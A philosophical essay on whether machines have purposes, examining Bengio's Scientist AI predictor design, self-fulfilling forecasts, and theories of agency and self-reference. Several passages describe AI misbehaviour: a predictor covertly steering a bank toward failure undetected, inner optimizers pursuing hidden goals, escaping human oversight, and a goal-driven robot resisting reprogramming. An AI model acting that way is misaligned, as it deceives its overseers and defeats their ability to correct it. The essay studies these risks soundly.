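Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, describe three "pillars" of agency, each of which comes in degrees. A system's *affordances* are the actions open to it. Its *intelligence* is its ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. It is *goal-directed* if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. They argue that a machine needs all three to be dangerous in the way they fear, so removing any one would be enough, but they restrict two as a precaution. Their proposed Scientist AI would be as intelligent as possible, but it would have no goals and could only give probabilities.

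Bengio and colleagues think that having a goal always involves an arbitrary choice between an outcome and its opposite. On their view, a chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. This preference is separate from its knowledge of chess, since a programmer could reverse the preference and the program would use the same knowledge to lose.

They contrast the chess program with a classifier trained on log likelihood. A classifier sorts things into categories, such as photographs of cats and dogs. Training on log likelihood scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. This rewards fitting the photographs and favours neither animal, so they say that the classifier is not goal-directed. They add that a classifier does have a preference if its makers give one category twice the weight of the other. If a blurred photograph is equally likely to show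 a cat or a dog, the ordinary classifier scores best on average by giving "cat" a probability of 0.5. With double weight on cats, it scores best by giving 2/3.

"Preference" seems too strong a word for this, because the lopsided classifier reports too many cats but does nothing that tends to produce more cats. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast reflects its makers' view that a missed fire is worse than a false alarm, but nobody would say that the alarm prefers fires. The extra weight biases the classifier's estimates, as the lopsided penalty biases the forecaster's, but it doesn't give the classifier a represented goal.

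### How the design works

Large language models are also trained to predict, but they predict text written mostly by people with goals. A letter that begs for money will most likely go on begging, so a model that learns to continue such letters, and then writes the continuation, behaves like somebody who wants money. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, suspect that this is one way training on prediction gives machines goals that nobody chose.

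Their design therefore starts by rewriting the data. Direct measurements, computed results and proven statements go in as facts. Almost everything else goes in as a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. If a blogger writes "Red is the best colour", the system learns only that the blogger wrote it. It must then explain why people wrote what they did, and one possible explanation is that what they wrote is true.

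Suppose that a drug company's brochure says a pill lowers fever. Before seeing the brochure, the system gives this a probability of 0.3. It estimates that the company would print the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. After seeing the brochure, the probability that the pill works is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.39

An independent laboratory then reports the same result, which it would do with probability 0.8 if the pill worked and 0.1 if it didn't. This raises the probability that the pill works to about 0.84. A language model trained on the brochure would mainly learn to imitate its style.

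The next component, the Predictor, takes a context *x* and a statement *y* and gives the probability that *y* is true, written Q(*y* | *x*). Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that *y* would have if one started with a broad set of possible explanations of the world and reweighted them correctly using all the data. Nobody could compute this exactly for such a large set, so a neural network has to approximate it.

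The Predictor is also *stateless*, meaning it keeps no memory from one question to the next. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that pursuing a goal requires a lasting record of that goal. Statelessness does make it harder to carry out a plan over many questions. But Dai's robot has its preference against blue in its program, so it can keep acting on it without remembering past events. Training could likewise fix a preference in a network's connections.

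The designers therefore rely more on how they would train the Predictor. Under their rule of *consequence-invariant* training, they may score it only on how well it fits a fixed set of data. They may not reward or select any version based on what happens when people read its answers. An engineer would break the rule if she released two versions, waited a year to see which one's forecasts came true, and kept the better one. She could use the year's events to train a later version, but only as more data for it to fit.

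The Predictor can still answer questions about what its answers would cause. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the design, says that the Predictor doesn't "care" about these consequences, and defines the word very minimally. A system cares about the consequences of its outputs if they "in some way influence the system's outputs". On this definition, the umbrella-carrying robot cares whether its owner gets wet, even if it feels nothing, because it would behave differently if the umbrella leaked. The definition is close to the causal test for agents.

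### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose a bank will fail with probability 0.95 if the published forecast of its failure is 0.5 or more, because its customers will rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is lower, the bank will fail with probability 0.05. We can score each possible forecast by its expected log loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. A lower score is better.

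| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.199 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.399 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.693 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.199 |

Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 are both accurate and have the same loss, so a machine cannot choose between them on accuracy alone, although publishing 0.95 will probably ruin the bank. A machine that preferred ruined banks could publish 0.95 every time, and nobody could detect that preference by checking its forecasts against events.

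In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the machine about an imaginary world in which its answer has no effect, perhaps because somebody deletes it at once. The machine then can't use its answer to steer events. One objection is that a predictor that ignores its own existence will predict worse, because people do read its answers. Suppose rumours give a bank a 0.6 chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. The right answer about the imaginary world is 0.6, but if the machine publishes that, customers panic and the real chance becomes 0.95. Their paper suggests having a second copy of the machine check whether releasing an answer would do harm, which might save the bank but wouldn't provide a correct forecast.

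The 2026 design handles this better, because the Predictor no longer has to pretend that it has no readers. Somebody can ask it how likely the bank is to fail *if the published forecast is 0.05*, and the answer is 0.05. Asked the same question about a published forecast of 0.95, it answers 0.95. Each question has only one correct answer. A published forecast *q* is consistent if it satisfies

q = Q(failure | context, do(published forecast = q))

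where "do" means that somebody sets the forecast to *q*. Both 0.05 and 0.95 satisfy this equation. The Predictor must represent its own published outputs to answer such questions, but it can treat them as events like any others, without first-person thought.

An ordinary program around the Predictor, the *scaffold*, then selects what to publish. Bengio and colleagues require people to write its rules explicitly and audit them. They allow a rule that selects the consistent forecast that would do less harm, here 0.05. The scaffold also has a *guardrail*, which uses the Predictor to compare the risk of publishing a forecast with the risk of saying nothing. It measures risk by the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Publishing 0.95 would raise the log-odds of failure from 0.41 (a probability of 0.6) to 2.94. If the limit were a rise of 1, the guardrail would withhold the forecast.

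Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose the government would rescue the bank if the forecast probability of failure were 0.5 or more, and that the real probability would be 0.05 with a rescue and 0.95 without one. The scaffold may publish the forecast that has the smallest error, which is 0.5, but the real probability would then be 0.05, so the forecast would still be off by 0.45.

In the first case, the machine as a whole tries to save the bank. By LawZero's definition, the scaffold cares about the bank, since it would publish something else if the customers reacted differently. The Predictor only predicts what would happen after each possible publication. This design puts the goal in the scaffold, where an auditor can read it.

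### Whether accuracy is itself a goal

A critic may say that the Predictor does have a goal, which is to be accurate. If having a goal means favouring one result over its opposite, then favouring accuracy over inaccuracy should count.

How much this matters depends on what the machine could do to become more accurate. If the bank instead fails with probability 0.99 after a high forecast and 0.10 after a low one, a forecast of 0.99 has an expected log loss of 0.056, and a forecast of 0.10 has a loss of 0.325. If the makers scored the machine on how its published forecasts turned out, they would be training it to ruin the bank, because a bank that is nearly certain to fail is easier to predict. LawZero makes the same point with a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game.

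This is why Bengio says that training must not try to reduce the errors the machine will make after its release, including errors it only anticipates. The fixed data describe past events. The machine cannot make those events easier to predict, so it can reduce the error only by changing its estimates.

The makers want the Predictor to be accurate, so accuracy is its assigned purpose. Training also works much like the feedback rule, since it repeatedly measures an error and corrects it. Kenton and colleagues might count the Predictor and its training together as an agent whose goal is to keep the error small. But once training is over, the Predictor computes an answer without comparing alternatives for their likely accuracy. The critic can reasonably call accuracy a goal of the whole process, but this doesn't give the finished Predictor a represented goal, let alone one it could advance by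 causing a bank run.

The reply doesn't cover everything Bengio's group would like to build. The 2025 paper also proposes a component that suggests scientific experiments, favouring those it expects to reduce uncertainty most. This component selects its outputs for their expected effect on what somebody will learn, so it has a represented goal even if the Predictor doesn't. Bengio and colleagues see the danger that it might tamper with its sources of information, and they want to exclude such plans from the experiments it considers.

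### Whether goals could arise inside the Predictor

Training rewards a network for accurate answers, not for how it reaches them. Such training therefore doesn't rule out a process inside the network that pursues a goal of its own and predicts accurately for as long as that serves the goal. Safety researchers call this kind of process an *inner optimizer*.

Prediction requires a machine to represent goals. To estimate how likely a grandmaster is to move her queen, the Predictor has to work out what she is trying to do. Her goal affects its answer, but only as a fact about her. If she decided to lose on purpose, an accurate Predictor would change its estimate without trying to stop her. Representing somebody's goal is therefore different from having it. An inner optimizer would also need a preference that pulled its answers away from the best estimate or determined which of several equally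 accurate answers it gave.

One 2025 argument against such a machine having goals is that goals make an explanation longer to describe. The system gives longer explanations less initial probability, halving it for each extra *bit*, or yes-or-no choice, in the description. Adding a hidden agent that takes 10 extra bits to describe would make an explanation initially 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable. This is a reason to expect the ideal posterior, the probabilities that exact calculation would give after accounting for the data, to favour explanations without hidden agents. It is a weaker reason to expect the same of the network that approximates the posterior.

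The 2026 paper addresses the network with a theorem. The designers first name a harm, such as the machine escaping human oversight. They call a predictor *dangerous* if releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of that harm above a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They then group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. The theorem says that the probability of having a dangerous predictor at any step *t* of training is no more than the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, multiplied by the most that training could increase that share within a group:

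ν_t{Q : Q is dangerous} ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here ν_t is the probability distribution over the predictors that training might have produced by step *t*, R_shell is the largest share before training, and C_bad is the multiplier. If at most one predictor in a billion in each group were dangerous, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability of producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

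Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If each mistake had a probability of 0.01 and all were independent, the probability of making every one would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This caution matters because a network's mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that had failed to learn that flattery can be harmful might make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason.

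They expect the multiplier to be small because consequence-invariant training gives the network no signal that points towards the harm. But the theorem assumes that training is limited in this way, and given that assumption, the proof is a few lines of algebra. Nobody can directly compute the multiplier or the share of predictors that are dangerous. Finding many dangerous predictors would disprove a claim that the share is small, but failing to find any would not prove it. The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the data or the starting probabilities, and that the ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail. It doesn't cover people who misuse honest answers, or mistakes caused by too little data.

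Even if every assumption held, the theorem would limit how dangerous a predictor could be, but it wouldn't show that the predictor had no purpose. A predictor that always slightly overstated one football club's chances might have a goal without being dangerous. Danger also doesn't require a goal, since a predictor's errors could combine by chance to cause harm.

The 2026 paper also defines what it would mean for a predictor to treat possible futures evenly, and tests the definition on a marker that moves one step left or right along the whole numbers. The chance of a step to the right equals whatever the predictor forecasts, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is accurate. The predictor could bring the marker to 5 by forecasting 3/4 for a step to the right whenever the marker was below 5, and 1/4 whenever it was above.

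The definition excludes this predictor. The line of numbers looks the same in a mirror, so a step right from 3 must get the same forecast as a step left from −3. The predictor that steers to 5 gives the first a probability of 3/4 and the second only 1/4. But a predictor that steered the marker to 0 would pass the test, because 0 is its own mirror image, even though it would push the marker back to 0 from either side, which is goal-directed behaviour by almost any standard. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also require only that training should not favour one of two mirror-image predictors over the other, not that the trained Predictor pass the test.

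Training a network on prediction doesn't have to produce goals, but neither the theorem nor the symmetry test guarantees that it won't. To find out whether a particular network develops goals, someone would have to train it and check.

### What exists so far

Most of Scientist AI is still a specification. The 2026 paper describes what rewriting the data must achieve but gives no finished procedure for it. Its arguments that the Predictor would understand questions about unobserved facts are informal, and its claims about accuracy hold only with enough data and computing power. LawZero's *Research* lists theoretical papers and an experiment on existing language models, but no trained Scientist AI.

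Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that building the system would take more engineers, researchers and computing power. LawZero had raised about $35 million by then, and a version to match the largest current models would cost billions. In the short term, LawZero's researchers plan to adapt existing language models as guardrails.

### Adding a program that acts on the answers

Even if somebody did build a Predictor with no goals, a short program could turn it into part of an agent. Suppose the program controls a robot standing outside a house, and its programmer wants the front door open. The program queries the Predictor for the probability that the door will be open in a minute if the robot pushes it, turns the handle or rings the bell. The Predictor returns 0.1, 0.7 and 0.4, so the robot turns the handle. The door is locked. The program includes this in its next queries,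 the probability for the handle falls to 0.05, and the robot rings the bell.

The 2025 paper warns that users could do this deliberately or by accident. Bengio doesn't regard this as a refutation, and told Wiblin that his group's next step after the guardrail is to design an agent on the same principles. He explained that you can ask an honest predictor which actions would achieve a goal safely, and use the answers as a policy for acting. He believes such an agent could have the same kind of safety guarantees as the Predictor, shown by the same kind of mathematics.

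If the programmer replaced "open" with "shut" in the program's questions, the robot would start trying to keep the door shut, although nobody had changed the Predictor. The preference is in the program, separate from the Predictor, just as the utility function in Dai's robot is separate from its grid. Unlike the intelligent module in Alexander's robot, which understood holograms but had no influence over the laser, the Predictor gives answers that determine everything the robot does. Together, the Predictor and the program make a robot with a represented goal, even though the part that does nearly all the thinking only analyses.

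## Whether having a purpose requires a sense of self

Nothing in the program of the robot at the front door corresponds to the thought "I". The right machine turns the handle only because an engineer connected the program to that machine's motors. If an identical robot stood beside it, the program could keep trying to open the door with no way to represent which of the two it controlled. Some philosophers would deny that such a machine acts at all, because they think action requires first-person thought.

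### The shopper and the two gods

The best-known example comes from *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), in which the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. Finally Perry realised that he was the shopper, stopped, and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

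Perry had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he was that shopper. He stopped when he came to believe "I am making a mess". Words such as "I" and "now" are *indexicals*, whose reference depends on who uses them and when. Perry calls the "I" in this belief essential because the belief no longer explains why he stopped if another description replaces it. "John Perry is making a mess" explains it only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had believed he was de Gaulle, "de Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained it just as well. Perry adds that if he had seen his own reflection without recognising it, he would have thought "He is making a mess" and pushed his cart faster.

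Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would learn something, although he already knew every fact about their world. Lewis concludes that he would be ascribing a property to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain.

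One can turn these cases into an argument about purpose:

1. Perry stopped because he came to believe "I am making a mess".
2. A belief that picked him out in another way would not explain this unless he also believed "I am that person".
3. So the explanation of his action requires a first-person belief.
4. Every action is like Perry's in this respect.
5. So nothing can act without first-person beliefs.
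6. Nothing can have a purpose unless it can act.
7. So nothing can have a purpose without first-person beliefs.

Strawson's Weather Watchers, who hope for sunshine but cannot act, already cast doubt on step 6. Step 4 generalises broadly from the case of a man who had lost track of who he was. Perry didn't argue for it in 1979, when he was mainly interested in what beliefs are. Lewis's gods seem to count against step 4, since each keeps throwing things without knowing which god he is.

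Lewis's own theory doesn't support the argument, because although it treats every belief as self-ascription, it doesn't require the believer to have a concept of itself. It is a theory about how to describe what someone believes. A man who believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it does. If a weather program has beliefs, then it too ascribes properties to itself whenever it predicts rain, but this isn't what people mean when they ask whether a robot has a sense of self.

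### Acting without "I"

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued against step 4 in their book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). In their main example, François ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. They explain that he ducks because he believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks. They think this explanation is complete without the belief "I am François".

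*The Inessential Indexical* also denies that Perry's supermarket case shows anything special about the first person. According to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it argues that explanations of action generally depend on how people are described, and that similar puzzles arise in the third person. Suppose Perry had discovered that the messy shopper was his friend Ann, and had phoned her. "Ann is making a mess" would explain the call, but "the shopper with the torn sack is making a mess" would not. Nobody would conclude from this that action in general requires thoughts about Ann.

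Cappelen and Dever (2017) need only one possible agent that acts without first-person thought to refute step 4. *Action Without the First Person Perspective* offers several, including a chief executive so absent-minded that his assistants scan his brain and bring him whatever he wants. The most useful example here is Robbie the Robot. His makers give him some basic movements, triggered by electric currents, and combine these into routines such as lifting and walking. Robbie builds a map of the world from his cameras and satellite signals, with coordinates measured from the centre of the earth. The map shows Robbie as one more object, labelled "R".

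Suppose a flat part of the map puts R at (2, 3) and two books at (5, 7) and (10, 3), in metres. To put a book on the table, the program compares the books' distances from R, 5 and 8 metres, and picks the first, which is nearer. It then subtracts R's coordinates from the book's and sends Robbie 3 metres east and 4 metres north. Subtracting the lamp's coordinates instead would give the route from the lamp to the book.

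Cappelen and Dever accept that this Robbie probably doesn't act yet, since he only carries out commands. They therefore give him a set of target maps. When the world comes close enough to one of these maps, Robbie moves things until the two match. He now has represented goals, and they challenge anyone who thinks he still isn't acting to say what is missing.

A critic could answer that "R" differs from the other labels because Robbie's steering depends on where R is. If somebody swapped it with the lamp's label, he would set off in the wrong direction. Ruth Millikan called this kind of label an *active self-name*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*. It is a name in someone's thought for a person whom the thinker knows how to move directly when thinking of that person by that name. Millikan denied that such a name is an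 indexical, because what it refers to doesn't depend on the context in which it occurs.

If "R" counts as a first-person representation, then first-person thought requires only a connection between a label and some motors, and a robot could have it without knowing, in any ordinary sense, which object it was. Cappelen and Dever reply similarly to the suggestion that they have secretly given Robbie first-person beliefs. If the term covers whatever beliefs are enough to produce action, then the claim that action requires first-person beliefs is true by definition and no longer interesting.

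They think their opponents make a more general mistake, which they call the *overrepresentation fallacy*. To catch a fly ball, a baseball player has to run so that the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation changes at a constant rate. He doesn't need any beliefs about tangents, as long as something in his eyes and legs is sensitive to that rate. Similarly, an agent may have to be in the right place relative to its target without having to represent its own location.

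### Bermúdez, Torre and Babb

José Luis Bermúdez tried to supply the missing argument for step 4. He holds that an explanation of an action is incomplete if somebody could have all the beliefs and desires it mentions and still not act. Suppose François has been hit on the head and thinks he is the waiter. He still wants François not to be shot and believes that François should duck, but he stays on his feet and shouts a warning across the room. Bermúdez thinks such confusion is always possible if the explanation leaves out "I", so he concludes that every impersonal explanation is incomplete.

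In their review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Understanding 'I'*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) argue that some actions can be explained by beliefs and desires that aren't about the agent. In their example, Herman closes a door when he sees that his daughter Nora is in danger. He needs to want Nora to be safe and to believe that closing the door will protect her, but he doesn't need any thought about himself.

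They also think that Bermúdez's standard is too strict. Alex picks up a glass because she wants water and believes there is some in it. Somebody tied to a chair could have the same desire and belief without being able to pick up the glass, but the desire and belief still explain why Alex did. Explanations assume normal conditions, which may include not being confused about one's identity. Alex wouldn't lift the glass if she believed that doing so would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, but not every complete explanation of lifting a glass has to mention a belief about torture.

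This reply is convincing, and Robbie gives another reason to doubt Bermúdez's argument. François can believe "I am not François" only because he can think "I". Robbie can't think "I", so he can't make this mistake. His map can put R in the wrong place, and somebody can connect his motors to the wrong label, but neither fault is a false belief about who he is. Bermúdez's argument therefore applies best to creatures that already have first-person thoughts, and doesn't show that every agent must have them.

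Stephan Torre and Dilip Ninan discuss two people who share the relevant beliefs and desires but act differently. François and his friend Anaïs both want François to be safe and both believe that he should duck. François ducks, and Anaïs runs for help. Cappelen and Dever had suggested that "François ducks" is an action that François can perform and Anaïs cannot. Ninan objects that either of them could duck, and the suggestion doesn't explain why only François does. Torre imagines that Anaïs has a magical power to make François duck but doesn't know about it. She presumably wouldn't use it, so it seems that an agent must also believe that the action is one of its own options.

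Somebody discovering an unfamiliar power may have to believe that it is available to them before they can use it. This is less plausible for the movements an agent starts with, since a baby can kick without first believing that it can. Two robots with identical maps could act differently solely because one robot's motors are connected to the label "R1" and the other's to "R2". Cappelen and Dever add that even if a first-person thought were needed to explain one such difference, this wouldn't show that every possible action needs one.

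Perry's solution to his puzzle separates what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" believe different things, since each belief is about a different person. But they share a state that, given normal desires, leads each of them to look in his own cart. Perry identifies this state partly by what it leads people to do. For a functionalist, a robot could be in a state with much the same role if a report of spilled sugar filed under its own label made it inspect its own load.

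Matthew Babb argues from intentions instead. According to Morgan's summary in *Impersonal Intentions* (2018), Babb holds that intentional action always involves intentions, and that every intention is about the agent who has it, in the first-person way. The view has some appeal. If a woman intends to close a door but the wind closes it, she gets what she wanted without carrying out her intention. She seems to have intended that *she* should close it.

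Morgan replies that at least some intentions could be impersonal, which is compatible with the facts Babb relies on. Someone might intend simply *to close the door*, with no mention of who is to do it. Similarly, the entry on Anscombe's shopping list is "butter", not "I buy butter", yet it guides the shopper because he has the list in his hand and uses it to shop. *Intention, Action, and De Se Indexicality* also rejects both Bermúdez's argument and Babb's, though it uses them to identify a large class of intentional actions that deserves separate treatment.

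Even if Babb is right, his conclusion is only about intentions. Wind blowing a blue bucket away would satisfy the preference of Dai's robot as fully as a successful shot would. The robot could therefore have a represented goal without having anything Babb would count as an intention.

"Now" may be harder to do without than "I". Perry describes a professor who knows that a meeting starts at noon but sits in his office until he realises it starts *now*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Daniel Morgan rejects Bermúdez's argument about the self but accepts a similar argument about time, because he doubts that any non-indexical thought could replace "now". A robot that must act at noon needs at least some way to respond when noon arrives.

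### A map with the robot at its centre

Perry himself later explained how someone can act from a location without representing who is there. In *Thought Without Representation* (1986), he describes seeing a cup of coffee and reaching for it. He needs to know the cup's distance and direction from him, yet he doesn't see himself as one of the objects in the scene. He argues that he doesn't need to, because the distances he sees are always from the same person, the one whose arm will move.

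He compares this with the people of an imaginary place, Z-land, who never travel or communicate with anyone elsewhere. When they see rain, they say "It's raining" and fetch their umbrellas. Their remarks concern the weather in Z-land, but they never think about Z-land and have no name for it. They would need one only if they began telephoning people in other places, where the weather might be different.

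A robot can work in the same way if its map measures everything from the robot. Suppose its battery charger is 3 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left, so the map lists it at (3, 4). When the robot rolls forward 1 metre, the program subtracts 1 from the first coordinate and lists the charger at (2, 4). The robot's goal is to bring the charger's entry to (0, 0). Unlike Robbie's map, this one has no label for the robot. The robot is always at (0, 0), so it has only the geometrical kind of self mentioned earlier.

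Now the robot receives the radio message "There is a faster charger 10 metres north of robot 7". It cannot use this unless something links "robot 7" with the centre of its map. Perry was in a similar position in the supermarket. He got information about himself from the sugar in the way people usually get information about somebody else, and he needed the thought "I" to connect the torn sack with his own cart. Systems therefore have more use for self-representation when they receive reports about themselves in the same form as reports about others. A robot in a warehouse full of robots will probably need it, while one that works alone with its own sensors may not.

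In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintains that there are essential indexicals, at least in the sense he originally intended. This is consistent with his coffee story, because people may need "I" to explain what happened in the supermarket but not to explain how they pick up a cup.

### Knowing what one is doing

Other philosophers connect agency with a richer kind of self-knowledge. Anscombe held that a man who is intentionally pumping water knows that he is pumping without having to watch his arms, and she called this *practical knowledge*. If he thinks he is filling the house's water supply but the pipe has burst, his mistake is in what he is doing. Anscombe also thought that someone who honestly says "I wasn't aware I was doing that" was not doing it intentionally under that description.

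Donald Davidson offered a counterexample. A man presses hard on a form to make ten legible carbon copies at once. He doubts that the tenth will be readable, so he doesn't know that he is making ten legible copies. If all ten come out, he has still made them intentionally. A defender of Anscombe can reply that the man at least knows he is writing and pressing hard in order to make the copies. That weakens the requirement, but it still seems that he must know something about what he is doing.

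Practical knowledge is required at most for intention and intentional action. Anscombe herself allowed that a cat stalking a bird has an intention, although the cat has no way to express it. A hungry animal can also have a represented goal whether or not it knows that it is pursuing food. Even in people this knowledge can be missing, because some patients make movements that look purposeful but feel to them as if somebody else were making them.

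The intelligent module in Alexander's robot doesn't have practical knowledge of the robot's mission, because it learns about the mission by watching, as the detective learns what the shopper is buying. A satnav comes slightly closer. It can display "Turn left in 200 metres" without watching the car to find out the route, because the turn is part of the route it chose. But the display is no reason to think that the satnav knows anything about itself. A machine can also describe its aims fluently without the description coming from whatever controls its behaviour, which makes language models' reports about themselves harder to interpret.

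### Caring about one's own motives

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguishes persons from other agents by comparing two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and takes the drug despite wanting a different desire to move him. This *second-order desire*, meaning a desire about his own desires, makes him a person in Frankfurt's sense. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, takes the drug without caring which of his desires moves him. Animals and small children are also wantons, but Frankfurt didn't deny that they want things.

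The wanton addict has purposes. He may spend all afternoon finding money, a dealer and somewhere to sit. But he has no view about whether this is how he wants to live. Caring about one's motives is therefore necessary for being a person, and perhaps for certain kinds of responsibility, but not for having a goal or an intention.

David Velleman drew a stronger conclusion from the unwilling addict. He thought that if a person can disown the desires that cause an action, those desires cannot be enough to make the person take part in it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He looked for a motive that nobody could disown and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Alfred Mele replied that the unwilling addict does take part in his action, but in a defective way. Mele seems right, since the addict himself picks up the syringe, however much he regrets it.

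Alexander remarks that a robot with a real goal would resist reprogramming, but this resistance would not require a second-order desire to protect the goal. A robot that wanted only to reduce the number of terrorists could stop a hacker for the same reason that it would stop somebody from stealing its ammunition. It would have to represent its own program as something that affects the world, but it would not have to care what kind of robot it was.

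Christine Korsgaard makes a different demand in *Self-Constitution* (2009). She thinks an action must come from the agent as a whole, not merely from a force inside it. Human beings are aware of their impulses and can ask whether to act on them, so they need principles to decide. By acting on principles, they make themselves into unified agents. One of her examples is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study for an exam but feels restless and goes for a walk. He passes a bookshop and a title attracts him, but before he finds the book, he meets a friend who invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without having the beer, and his head hurts too much to study.

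Jeremy hardly completes anything, and Korsgaard thinks a person who always lived like this would barely count as an agent. Yet he has a purpose at each step. He goes into the shop to look at the book and into the bar to have a beer. Unity explains how someone keeps a purpose when another becomes tempting, which is close to the role Bratman wanted intentions to play, but it doesn't explain how someone has a purpose in the first place.

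Korsgaard doesn't require reflection of every agent either. In her view, instincts govern an animal as principles govern a person, so animals act even though they never choose what governs them. Her full account of self-constitution, in which someone reflects on principles and adopts them, is best read as a condition for being a responsible person. The weaker demand for unity applies more widely, and Alexander's robot fails it once the module is added, because the module might be horrified while the laser kept firing.

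### The spider and the boy

Frankfurt's *The Problem of Action* (1978) gives an example of action without self-reflection. It compares a spider walking across the ground with one whose legs a boy is moving with strings. The legs could follow the same path in both cases, but only the first spider is moving them. Frankfurt thought philosophers had concentrated too much on features peculiar to people, and that the contrast between doing something and merely having it happen also applies to much simpler creatures.

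He explained the difference in terms of *guidance*. A movement is purposive if it adjusts when something interferes with it, but the agent may not be the one adjusting it. A person's pupils widen when the light fades, which serves a purpose, but a mechanism in the person widens them, not the person. When the spider walks, the spider itself guides its legs. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. A driver who lets his car coast downhill is still guiding it if he is ready to steer or brake.

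Tyler Burge's *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009) considers when the guidance comes from the whole creature. Burge counts behaviour as primitive agency if it is coordinated behaviour of the whole organism and comes from the organism's central capacities for behaviour. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, meets this standard when it swims by beating its thousands of tiny hairs. Its digestion doesn't, although digestion also serves a purpose. Burge thinks this kind of agency is older than perception and needs no representation, and that philosophers who begin with intentions miss it.

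If Burge and Frankfurt are right, goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a sense of self, and the spider can be the source of what it does without one. Their examples are weaker evidence about represented goals, because the paramecium has none, according to Burge, and a spider walking across a floor might not either. Robbie and Dai's robot are better evidence that a system can represent a goal without a sense of self.

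The distinction between part and whole also applies to machines. A fan that speeds up when a robot's processor gets hot resembles the pupil of an eye, whereas driving to the charger uses the robot's sensors, map and wheels together. An operator with a remote control would do to the robot what the boy does to the spider. But Burge ties agency to the natural functions of organisms, so his account doesn't settle whether the robot's driving is agency in his sense or only resembles it. This question leads back to the disagreement between Millikan, the enactivists and others about whose norms a machine follows.

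### A robot that works out its own shape

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, 2006) describes a robot they built that shows what self-representation can add. The robot has four legs, eight motorised joints, joint-angle sensors and two tilt sensors. Its programmers gave it information about which parts it had, but not how they fitted together.

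The robot first makes an arbitrary movement and records how its body tilts. The program then searches for several models of how the parts are arranged that would have produced the same readings. Next, it looks for a movement for which the models' predictions differ most. If one model predicts that raising a certain joint will tip the body left and another predicts right, the result will count against at least one of them. The robot makes the movement, and the program revises the models. After 16 movements, the program uses the best model to work out, in simulation, how to move forward, and the robot tries the result on the floor.

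Bongard and his colleagues compared this method with two versions that chose their test movements at random, running each 30 times. The method that looked for disagreement found the correct layout of the body in 13 runs, and the random versions did so in 7 and 8. Choosing informative movements helped considerably, but the robot still got its own shape wrong in most runs.

They then removed the lower part of one leg. The old model no longer fitted the sensor readings, so the robot went back to testing and revising its models. The new models included the shortened leg. The program used the best one to design a different gait, and the robot limped forward.

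Lipson's group has since made such models more general. In 2019, Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson had a robot arm make about a thousand random movements and trained a neural network on the results. The arm could use the network to plan different tasks, such as picking up small balls and putting them in a cup. When the researchers replaced one section with a deformed part, the arm adjusted its model and resumed work. In 2022, Boyuan Chen and colleagues had an arm use images from five cameras to learn what space its body occupied. Lipson has described this research as a step towards self-awareness in machines.

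The 2006 robot clearly represented its own body and could discover that its body had changed. But the programmers gave it the purpose of moving forward before it had a model of itself, and that purpose stayed the same when the model was wrong, when it was correct and when it described a damaged body. They could have specified backward movement instead and used the same model to achieve it. The self-model therefore gave the robot better means to a purpose it already had.

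A robot can also adapt to damage without working out what is wrong with its body. In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Antoine Cully and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a large collection of gaits and predictions of how well each would work on an undamaged body. When they damaged a leg, the robot tried a promising gait, measured its speed, and used the result to update its predictions for similar gaits. It usually found a good way to walk in under two minutes.

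In the first stage of the 2006 experiment, the robot chooses movements for which its models predict different outcomes, so that it can improve its estimate of its own shape. This is a represented goal, like an inquirer's, and it is about the robot itself. But the programmers supplied this goal too, and the robot pursues it while its self-model is still mostly wrong.

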